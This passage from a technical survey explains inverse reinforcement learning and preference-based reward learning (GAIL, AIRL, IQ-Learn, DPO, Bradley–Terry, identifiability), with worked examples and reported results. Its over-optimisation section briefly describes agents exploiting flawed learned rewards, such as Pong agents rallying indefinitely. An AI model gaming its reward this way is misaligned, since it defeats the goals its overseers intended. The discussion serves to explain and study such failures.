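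The classifier receives equal numbers of pairs from the expert and the policy. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the expert. Let p_expert and p_policy be the frequencies of a particular pair in the two sets. Training maximises the average log-probability of the correct label, to which this pair contributes

p_expert log D + p_policy log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_expert / D = p_policy / (1 − D), and therefore

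D\* = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy).

Dividing D\* by 1 − D\* leaves p_expert / p_policy, so

log D\* − log(1 − D\*) = log( p_expert / p_policy ).

This quantity can serve as a reward. If a pair makes up 3% of the expert's data and 1% of the policy's, D\* is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. The reward is negative for anything the policy does more often than the expert. The classifier estimates the ratio of the two frequencies directly, so there is no need to compute a partition function.

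GAIL uses −log(1 − D) as its reward, which also rises with D. It alternates one small update of the classifier with one small update of the policy. GAIL needs demonstrations and an environment to practise in, and it produces a policy. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

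Training two networks against each other can be unstable. Suppose the expert takes the faster of two routes 80% of the time and the policy always takes it. The slower route then appears only in the expert's data, so D approaches 1 there and the reward for that route grows without limit. A policy that fully maximised this reward would switch to the slower route every time, and the next classifier would then reward the faster route in the same way. Small updates dampen the swings, but the results remain sensitive to the training settings.

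Another problem appears when training succeeds. Once the policy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, so the classifier gives every action the same score and cannot be used to train a new policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by building the policy's own probabilities into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

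Only f is learned. Substituting this expression for D into the reward gives log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term, −log π(a | s), averages to the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy IRL. When D reaches ½, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which still differs between actions. For example, f would be −0.22 for the faster paved route and −1.61 for the slower one.

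An f of this kind only encodes what the expert did on the old map. The full method, AIRL, therefore splits f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is a reward for being in a state and h accounts for the value of what can follow. Under conditions discussed in a later section, g is the expert's true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues learned g from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on g. That policy scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59.

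AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on the intact robot. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the expert 1,538. A version that classified whole trajectories instead of single steps scored only 461. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of whole-trajectory estimates and to overfitting by the classifier.

### Starting from the expert's states

Adversarial methods still have to explore. Swamy and colleagues reduce this exploration by starting the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. In a 20-step task, one of their algorithms first learns what to do at step 20, starting from states the expert had reached by then. It then learns step 19 with the policy for step 20 fixed, and continues back to the first step. Each stage learns a single decision, and the amount of practice needed grows with the cube of the task's length instead of exponentially.

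The drawback is that the learner practises mainly from states the expert reached, not those its own mistakes would lead to. Its loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, as in behaviour cloning, whereas the loss of standard IRL grows at most linearly if its inner loop succeeds. FILTER, a compromise by the same researchers, starts some practice runs from the expert's states and the rest from the usual starting point. With 25 demonstrations, it found good policies considerably faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. For walking robots, starting half the runs from the expert's states worked better than starting all of them there, but the reverse was true in mazes, where exploration is harder.

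Many simulators can start from an arbitrary state, but a physical robot generally cannot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative that adds the expert's recorded steps to the experience the policy learns from. On four simulated robots, policies trained this way reached 90% of the expert's performance after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps, considerably sooner than without the expert's data.

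### Inverse soft-Q learning

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove both the inner loop and the opposing classifier. The soft Bellman equation calculates the action values Q from a reward. Rearranged, it calculates the reward from Q:

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), with V calculated from Q as before.

If the next state is random, V(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states. Any Q determines both a reward and a policy, exp(Q − V), that is optimal for that reward when the objective includes an entropy bonus, so training only has to adjust Q.

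The training objective is the expert's discounted total reward, minus the value V of the starting state, minus a penalty on large rewards. For the faster paved route, the first two terms give −4.62 − (−4.40) = −0.22, which is the logarithm of 80%. In general, they add up to the log-probability of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning also maximises. The penalty, which behaviour cloning lacks, applies to r. Because r depends on the next state, the penalty makes training take account of where each action leads.

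IQ-Learn can learn from demonstrations alone or also practise in the environment. With practice and a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations, working from screen images, it matched the expert at the Atari game Space Invaders and came close at Pong and Breakout. On a one-legged hopping robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

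When actions are continuous, the sum over actions in V becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so IQ-Learn must train a separate policy network to approximate it. The larger weakness is that Q mixes the reward with the environment's transitions. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the recovered reward hard to reuse where the transitions differ. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods use data to learn how the environment works, then subtract that knowledge, and can introduce errors in the process. This objection is weaker for language models, discussed later, because their transitions are already known.

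### Stability guarantees

Other non-adversarial methods keep a separate reward network, which is easier to reuse. One of them, ML-IRL, alternates a round of policy improvement with a single gradient step on the reward. It aims to make the expert's actions more probable, but a step that is too large can make them less so. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to guarantee that this never happens. They prove that, after any change to the reward,

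log-probability of the expert's actions ≥ G − Cε.

Here G is the expert's total under the new reward minus the old policy's total, which includes entropy. ε is the largest change in the reward for any state–action pair, and C is a constant. Trust Region Reward Optimization chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side. The log-probability then never falls, as long as the algorithm finds the exact optimal policy for every reward.

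This guarantee is weak because C is so large. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is about 192,000. Changing the reward by at most ε can raise G by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. Leaving the reward unchanged is then the safest choice, and it satisfies the guarantee without any learning. The same holds for any number of actions and any discount factor.

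The practical version, PIRO, replaces C with a much smaller coefficient that it adjusts during training. It therefore gives up the formal guarantee, and the case for it rests on experiments. Chen and colleagues gave each method one demonstration per task, or ten for the robot hand:

| Average score | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
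| Four-legged robot | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopping robot | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 11.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −594 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

On the first two tasks, ML-IRL had already made most of the improvement over the adversarial methods. PIRO's clearest advantage was in the maze, and on the robot hand task no method came close to the expert. Avoiding adversarial training was not enough, since f-IRL, which is also non-adversarial, scored only 980 on the four-legged robot.

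Rankings like these depend heavily on the set-up. With one demonstration, IQ-Learn nearly matched the humanoid expert in its developers' tests but reached only a third of the expert's score in those by Chen and colleagues. Their tests used the same batch sizes and number of training steps for all the methods, which may have suited some better than others. PIRO was slower than GAIL, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14. It also needs fresh runs of the current policy for every reward update, which would take a lot of time on a physical robot.

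## How learning from human comparisons relates to IRL

The algorithms described so far learn a reward from an expert's actions, whereas RLHF usually learns one from human comparisons. Their equations are closely related because both normally rely on the noisy-choice model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a rater compares two trajectories with total rewards R₁ and R₂. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability that she prefers the first is

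P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and a difference of one point gives the option with the higher reward a 73% chance of being preferred. Elo ratings in chess turn a difference in rating into a probability of winning in much the same way.

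A reward model learns by making the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes the loss

−log σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) ),

and training minimises the average loss over all comparisons.

Suppose people who have never driven routes A and B read descriptions of them, and 75% prefer A. Route A scores 4(w₂ − w₁) points more than route B, so σ(4(w₂ − w₁)) = 0.75, which gives 4(w₂ − w₁) = ln 3. The drivers' choices gave the same equation. The average loss is 0.69 if the model scores the routes equally, and it falls to a minimum of 0.56 when the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. At a gap of 3 the loss rises to 0.80, because the model then assigns a very low probability to preferring B, although a quarter of the raters did.

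The model assumes that all the judgements reflect a single set of scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show how this assumption can fail when developers pool the judgements of several people. Suppose one rater ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair.

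### Choosing between two options or among all of them

The drivers' choices and the raters' comparisons led to the same equation because the drivers had only two routes. In general, a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the demonstrator could have produced. Suppose the city opens a third route, C, which takes 21 minutes on paved road. With the weights found earlier, 51% of drivers would take A, 17% B and 32% C. Raters who see only A and B would still prefer A 75% of the time.

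Drivers still choose A three times as often as B, so with enough traffic an observer could work from that ratio and ignore C. But on a real map, most of the billions of possible routes get no traffic. An observer who sees one drive has to calculate how probable that route was among all the alternatives, which requires the partition function. In a comparison, the probability of preferring A is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), and the partition function cancels because it divides every term.

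The gradients are related in the same way. With both comparisons and demonstrations, each training step moves the weights towards the features of the chosen option and away from the model's average features over all the options. That average has only two terms for a comparison but may have billions for a demonstration, so methods such as guided cost learning have to estimate it from samples.

Rankings lie between pairwise comparisons and demonstrations. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of K answers as a series of noisy choices, in which the rater picks the best of the K, then the best of those left, and so on. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the options are all possible trajectories and the data record only the top choice, it is maximum-entropy IRL. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023)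 uses this shared model to analyse both RLHF and maximum-entropy IRL, and derives the first bound on how much data maximum-entropy IRL needs. It also examines OpenAI's shortcut for InstructGPT of splitting each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 separate pairs. The shortcut converges on the right reward, but fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise estimates when there is plenty of data.

### Corrections and off switches

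Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to many other kinds of feedback. They treat each kind as a noisy choice and ask which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every feasible trajectory | That trajectory |
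| Correction, such as pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned motion, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving the robot alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |

As in Bayesian IRL, the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(αR), where R is the reward of the trajectory that option represents and α measures how reliably the person picks good options. Suppose a robot has two equally plausible hypotheses about its current plan: carrying on has a reward three points lower than stopping, or one point higher. With α = 1, a person would press the off switch with probability 95% in the first case and 27% in the second. If she presses it, the probability that the plan was bad rises from 50% to 78%. The robot can then avoid similar plans.

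Taking feedback literally can be misleading because people tend to praise or punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person had expected.

The main risk in learning from demonstrations or corrections is that nobody records which options the person had, so the learner has to guess them. A lorry driver may always take route A because route B, which is unpaved, has a weight limit. An observer who doesn't know about the limit will conclude that she dislikes unpaved roads. A comparison avoids this problem by showing the rater both options.

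Because every kind of feedback gives a probability for the same reward, a learner can combine different kinds or work out which to request next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later.

### Acting and judging

A demonstrator must be able to perform the task. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* points out that people often can't demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, but they can judge it on video. Sun and van der Schaar similarly note that chatbot users find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A learner can also outperform the people who judge it, because the best option they see may be better than anything they could produce.

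Comparisons are usually easier to collect than demonstrations, but each one contains less information. A comparison between two options carries at most one bit, while a demonstrated choice among 3.5 billion routes can carry up to about 32 bits.

Raters also judge only what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard rewards for the simulated robots they used, because forces don't show up in a video. Raters don't bear the consequences of their judgments either. A rater can recommend a slower route without arriving late, unlike the driver who takes it.

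With comparisons, the learner can choose the questions, and Sun and van der Schaar describe several ways to automate the choice. A simple one is to ask about the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. Another is to choose questions that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers determine all the weights together. In the route example, if every question is about A and B, the answers reveal only the difference between the weights, so the determinant stays at zero. It becomes positive once someone also compares the two paved routes.

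The two methods also collect human data at different times. In IRL, experts normally record demonstrations before training starts, and the algorithm then compares these with the policy's own trajectories, which need no human labels. In RLHF, people can keep judging the policy's latest outputs as it learns, so their labels cover situations that its new behaviour leads to.

### The 2017 experiments

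Christiano and colleagues tested whether a few hours of such judgements could replace a programmed reward. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, modified to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the clips differ greatly in reward.

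On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, the agent never completed the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

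The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25.

They also tried numerical scores instead of comparisons, with simulated raters whose answers came from the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. To save labels, they chose pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed, but this made performance worse on some tasks.

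### Direct preference optimisation

Standard RLHF trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective: the average reward R(x, y) of an answer y to a prompt x, minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises this objective is

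π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y′ | x) exp( R(x, y′)/β ) over all possible answers y′.

To check this, take logarithms and rearrange to get

R(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for R turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

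Z(x) is again a partition function, summed over every possible answer, and computing it is impractical. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − β log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ),

where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. Training adjusts π alone. It needs no separate reward model, and it doesn't have to generate answers along the way.

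The quantity β log(π/π₀) is an *implicit reward*. Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises one answer's probability from 5% to 50% and lowers another's from 5% to 1%. Their implicit rewards are 0.23 and −0.16, which imply a prediction that about 60% of raters prefer the first. IQ-Learn similarly recovers a reward from a policy's action values. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, β log(π/π₀) can represent any reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding that amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

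In practice, the implicit reward can be poor at identifying the preferred answer. Zeng and colleagues trained a DPO model and a separate reward model on the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. On average, the separate model scored the preferred answer higher in 71% of pairs, compared with 51% for the DPO model, which is barely better than chance.

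DPO can also produce a different policy from RLHF. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the starting model gives answers 1 and 2 with equal probability and never gives answer 3, and raters prefer 1 to 2. RLHF trains the model to give answer 1, because the penalty on answer 3 is infinite. The DPO loss is minimized when the probability of answer 2 falls to zero, however much of that probability moves to answer 3, which no rater has seen. DPO's derivation assumes that π is the best policy for some reward, but the training loss does not enforce this.

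### Why a separate reward model can help

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later comparisons have often favoured RLHF. Zeng and colleagues report one in which GPT-4 rated the answers of a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as better in 42% of cases and those of a DPO model as better in 30%, with the rest tied.

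This is puzzling, because a reward model is computed from the comparisons and cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The answers that the policy generates during reinforcement learning don't add any such information either, since no person has judged them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes that the advantage comes from tasks in which checking an answer is simpler than producing one. The rules for checking a sudoku, for instance, fit in a few lines, while a method for solving one is much longer. When the reward is that simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO has to search the full set, so it needs more data. Ng and Russell similarly argued that a reward describes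 a task more succinctly than a policy does.

Zeng and colleagues emphasise that a reward model can also score the new answers a policy produces as it changes, whereas DPO in its original form learns only from the recorded pairs. DPO does better if developers keep collecting new comparisons during training.

### Whether RLHF is a kind of IRL

Researchers use the terms differently. Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as IRL, because both infer people's objectives from data about their choices. Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that the IRL objective becomes the reward-model loss when there are only two possible actions.

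*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes IRL and RLHF as related but distinct. It uses "IRL" for learning from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour, and "RLHF" for learning from paired preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls some preference-based methods an alternative to classical IRL. Markus Wulfmeier is an author of both the 2024 paper and the one by Zeng and colleagues, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about how to define the two terms.

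The broad definition fits the mathematics, but it can mislead readers about the guarantees. Abbeel and Ng could guarantee that a learner would do about as well as the expert because they had an expert to match. Comparisons don't provide that standard, so if a rater sees two dangerous drives, their preference shows only which is less dangerous. The narrower definition is therefore more useful when choosing a method.

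### Over-optimisation

A policy can score very well on a learned reward and still behave badly. This is called *over-optimisation*, and it happens because optimisation favours any behaviour the learned reward scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer will appear about 2.5 points better than average, and all of that advantage will be error. Searching through more answers makes the apparent advantage larger. Gao and colleagues (2022) found that the true reward first rises during training and then falls, even though the policy is still optimising the learned one.

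Christiano and colleagues saw an extreme case when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely avoids this, because raters can mark down bad behavior once it appears.

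Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons does not always produce a good policy. They assume a reward that is linear in d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), apart from a term for the level of confidence. But this measure weights errors by how well the comparisons cover the features concerned. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer may therefore choose one that raters rarely saw and whose score is high by chance. On some problems, such a policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 points on average, whatever the value of n. Marking down answers that are poorly represented in the data, an approach called pessimism, makes this shortfall shrink at the same √(d/n) rate, provided the data cover the best answers well enough. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect.

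Rewards inferred from demonstrations have the same weakness. In guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, each update lowers the reward for behavior that is more common in the current policy than in the expert, so an exploit tends to lose its reward soon after the policy finds it. A reward reused after training no longer gets these corrections. For example, Finn and colleagues' reward for pouring almonds worked well for the policy learned alongside it, but a new policy trained on the finished reward usually failed.

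## What behaviour and comparisons cannot reveal

A learned reward can be wrong because there was too little data. More data may not fix this, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour or judgements. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data would be enough to determine it.

### Why choices leave the reward open

Under the noisy-choice model, a driver's choices at a junction satisfy

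log( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Rawat and Rust point out that even a perfect record of a driver's policy gives only the differences in long-run value between actions available in the same state. It doesn't separate the immediate reward for taking a road from the value of where the road leads, so she may take it because she enjoys it or because she likes what comes afterwards.

A map with 1,000 junctions and three exits from each has 3,000 unknown rewards. The three probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. That leaves 1,000 unknowns, one for each junction. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these are the values of the states. An observer can choose any values V(s) at all, and exactly one reward will then explain the policy:

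r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If V is zero everywhere, the reward is log π(a | s), which only restates the policy, as in the simpler version of adversarial IRL.

### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Moving to a state with a high potential earns a bonus, and leaving it brings an equal penalty, apart from discounting by γ.

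To see why this changes no optimal policy, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, or is zero if the trip ends in a state with no potential. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Noisy choices don't change either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same.

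Shaping can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to a bridge and turning right leads to a tunnel. The two routes are equally good, and drivers split evenly between them. Ignoring discounting, an observer could explain this with a reward that gives 5 points for turning left and takes them back when the driver leaves the bridge. Then the city swaps the roads, so that left leads to the tunnel. If the reward still attaches the 5 points to turning left, the totals are as follows:

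| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Original roads | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Roads swapped | 5 | −5 |

The routes are still equally good, but the left one now looks 10 points better, so the noisy-choice model predicts that over 99.99% of drivers will take it.

The mistake would not occur if the bonus were for reaching the bridge, because the bonus would then move with the bridge and cancel out again. But on the original roads, turning left always meant reaching the bridge, so we can't tell from the drivers' behaviour which version is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward can fit all the behaviour in the old environment and still give any average reward to each action whose consequences have changed.

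### Ways to restore uniqueness

One remedy is to observe behaviour driven by the same preferences in more than one environment. In the example, drivers would still split evenly after the swap, which rules out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant added to the reward at every step, if the actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

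People with different discount factors can provide the same information. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 5.56 on leaving the bridge cancels a bonus of 5 for turning left. An impatient driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would count that penalty as only 2.78, so she would turn left 90% of the time. If impatient drivers also split evenly, the bonus can't be part of the drivers' reward. A known deadline sometimes helps too, because people's choices change as it approaches while their rewards stay the same.

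These results assume perfect knowledge of the policies. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward. The observer must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested a small problem with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. Every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

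*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that chooses the environments in which to observe an expert who acts optimally. The number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but the algorithm must be able to create any environment. This is impractical in settings such as driving, where a city can't rebuild its roads to learn about its drivers.

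Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the shaped reward for the bridge, because drivers leaving the bridge and the tunnel arrive at the same place, and a state-only reward can't take 5 points from one group and not the other. Adversarial IRL's claim to recover the true reward depends on this assumption and on each action in a given state having only one possible outcome.

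Even then, whether the reward can be identified depends on which choices the environment offers. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state offers a choice between them. When actions are deterministic, a reward that depends only on the state can be identified, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of these links connects all the states. Suppose a lorry driver must return to the depot after every delivery. She chooses between customers, but never between a customer and the depot. Adding 1 point for being at the depot and subtracting 1/γ for being at any customer changes none of her choices, so nobody can infer from them how much she likes the depot.

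Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one *reference action* in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, who can always stop. The reward for stopping is set to zero, and all other rewards are measured relative to it. But this assumption can be wrong without making the fit any worse. If stopping is worth more late at night, when readers need sleep, the model will underestimate how much they enjoy the story at night. Its predictions will be right until something changes, such as the price of the next episode. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an analyst doesn't always need to identify the reward.

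### What comparisons can add

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined, apart from rewards for steps that can never happen:

| Data | Rewards that remain indistinguishable |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any that make the same actions best in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations under the noisy-choice model | Any that differ by potential shaping, or in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states |
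| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Any that differ by potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | At least any that differ only in scale, and sometimes many more |

Segments are informative because a segment can end before the shaping bonus has been subtracted again. If one segment ends on the bridge and another ends in the tunnel, the shaped reward predicts that 99% of raters will prefer the one that ends on the bridge, so an even split would rule out that reward.

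The result is less reassuring in practice because it requires raters to judge only what happens in the clip. A rater who favours a clip for ending in a promising position is adding something like a potential, which the reward model may then learn as part of the reward. The result also requires clips of different lengths. If the two clips are always the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect the comparison between them.

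Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. Suppose a rater always prefers a clear road to ordinary traffic, and ordinary traffic to a jam. Her answers give the order of her preferences but not their strength, so they can't show whether she would give up ordinary traffic for an even chance of a clear road or a jam. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that she makes more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so how often she makes them shows how far apart the options are. If her mistakes have some other cause, such as tiredness, the inferred distances will be wrong.

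### When the model of people is wrong

All these results depend on people choosing in the way the model describes. Suppose a driver takes an old road every day because she hasn't heard about a new bypass. In the noisy-choice model, mistakes vary from day to day, so fitting it to her choices will wrongly imply that she strongly dislikes the bypass.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors of this kind are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by how an action's average reward is divided among its next states, by a positive scale factor, or by a combination of these. A noisy-choice observer can therefore safely misjudge how noisy a person is overall, since that only rescales the reward. Most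 other mistakes are not safe. For example, the ranking can be wrong if the observer assumes constant noise but the person is noisier at complicated junctions than at simple ones.

A wrong discount factor is another example. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between 5 points now and 10 points at the next step. An observer who assumes 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is 5.56 points instead of 10.

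*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of behaviour is wrong. Its measure ignores differences between rewards that don't affect how they rank policies, and gives a distance from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite ones. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very slight error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the reward. This can happen when people are almost indifferent between two options. If 50.1% of drivers turn left, the inferred reward favours left, and if 49.9% do, it favours right. The distance between these two rewards is 1, although the behaviour is almost the same. The measure makes this case look worse than it is, because it leaves out the size of the rewards, which would show that little was at stake.

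Hong, Bhatia and Dragan were more hopeful in 2022. They also found that small, carefully constructed biases in the model of the person could cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models would reliably give better rewards. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions are hard to justify. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false for the reasons given above. Another is a technical condition on the shape of the likelihood, and Hong and colleagues left open whether it normally holds. Their measure of error, the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, is also not a good guide to behaviour, because doubling every reward can produce a large distance while leaving every policy's rank unchanged.

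### Separating goals from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that people's biases and goals cannot be inferred together without further assumptions. Inferring both would otherwise be an obvious way to avoid the risk of assuming the wrong biases.

A person can be described by a reward and a *planner*, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. Observers see only the behaviour. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her in more situations doesn't help.

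Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Several absurd explanations then do very well:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the person's actual behaviour | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
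| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| The reverse of her true planner | The opposite of her true reward |

Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short piece of code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three explanations in the table need little more than that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last one describes someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and is consistently very bad at getting it. It adds only two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is about as simple.

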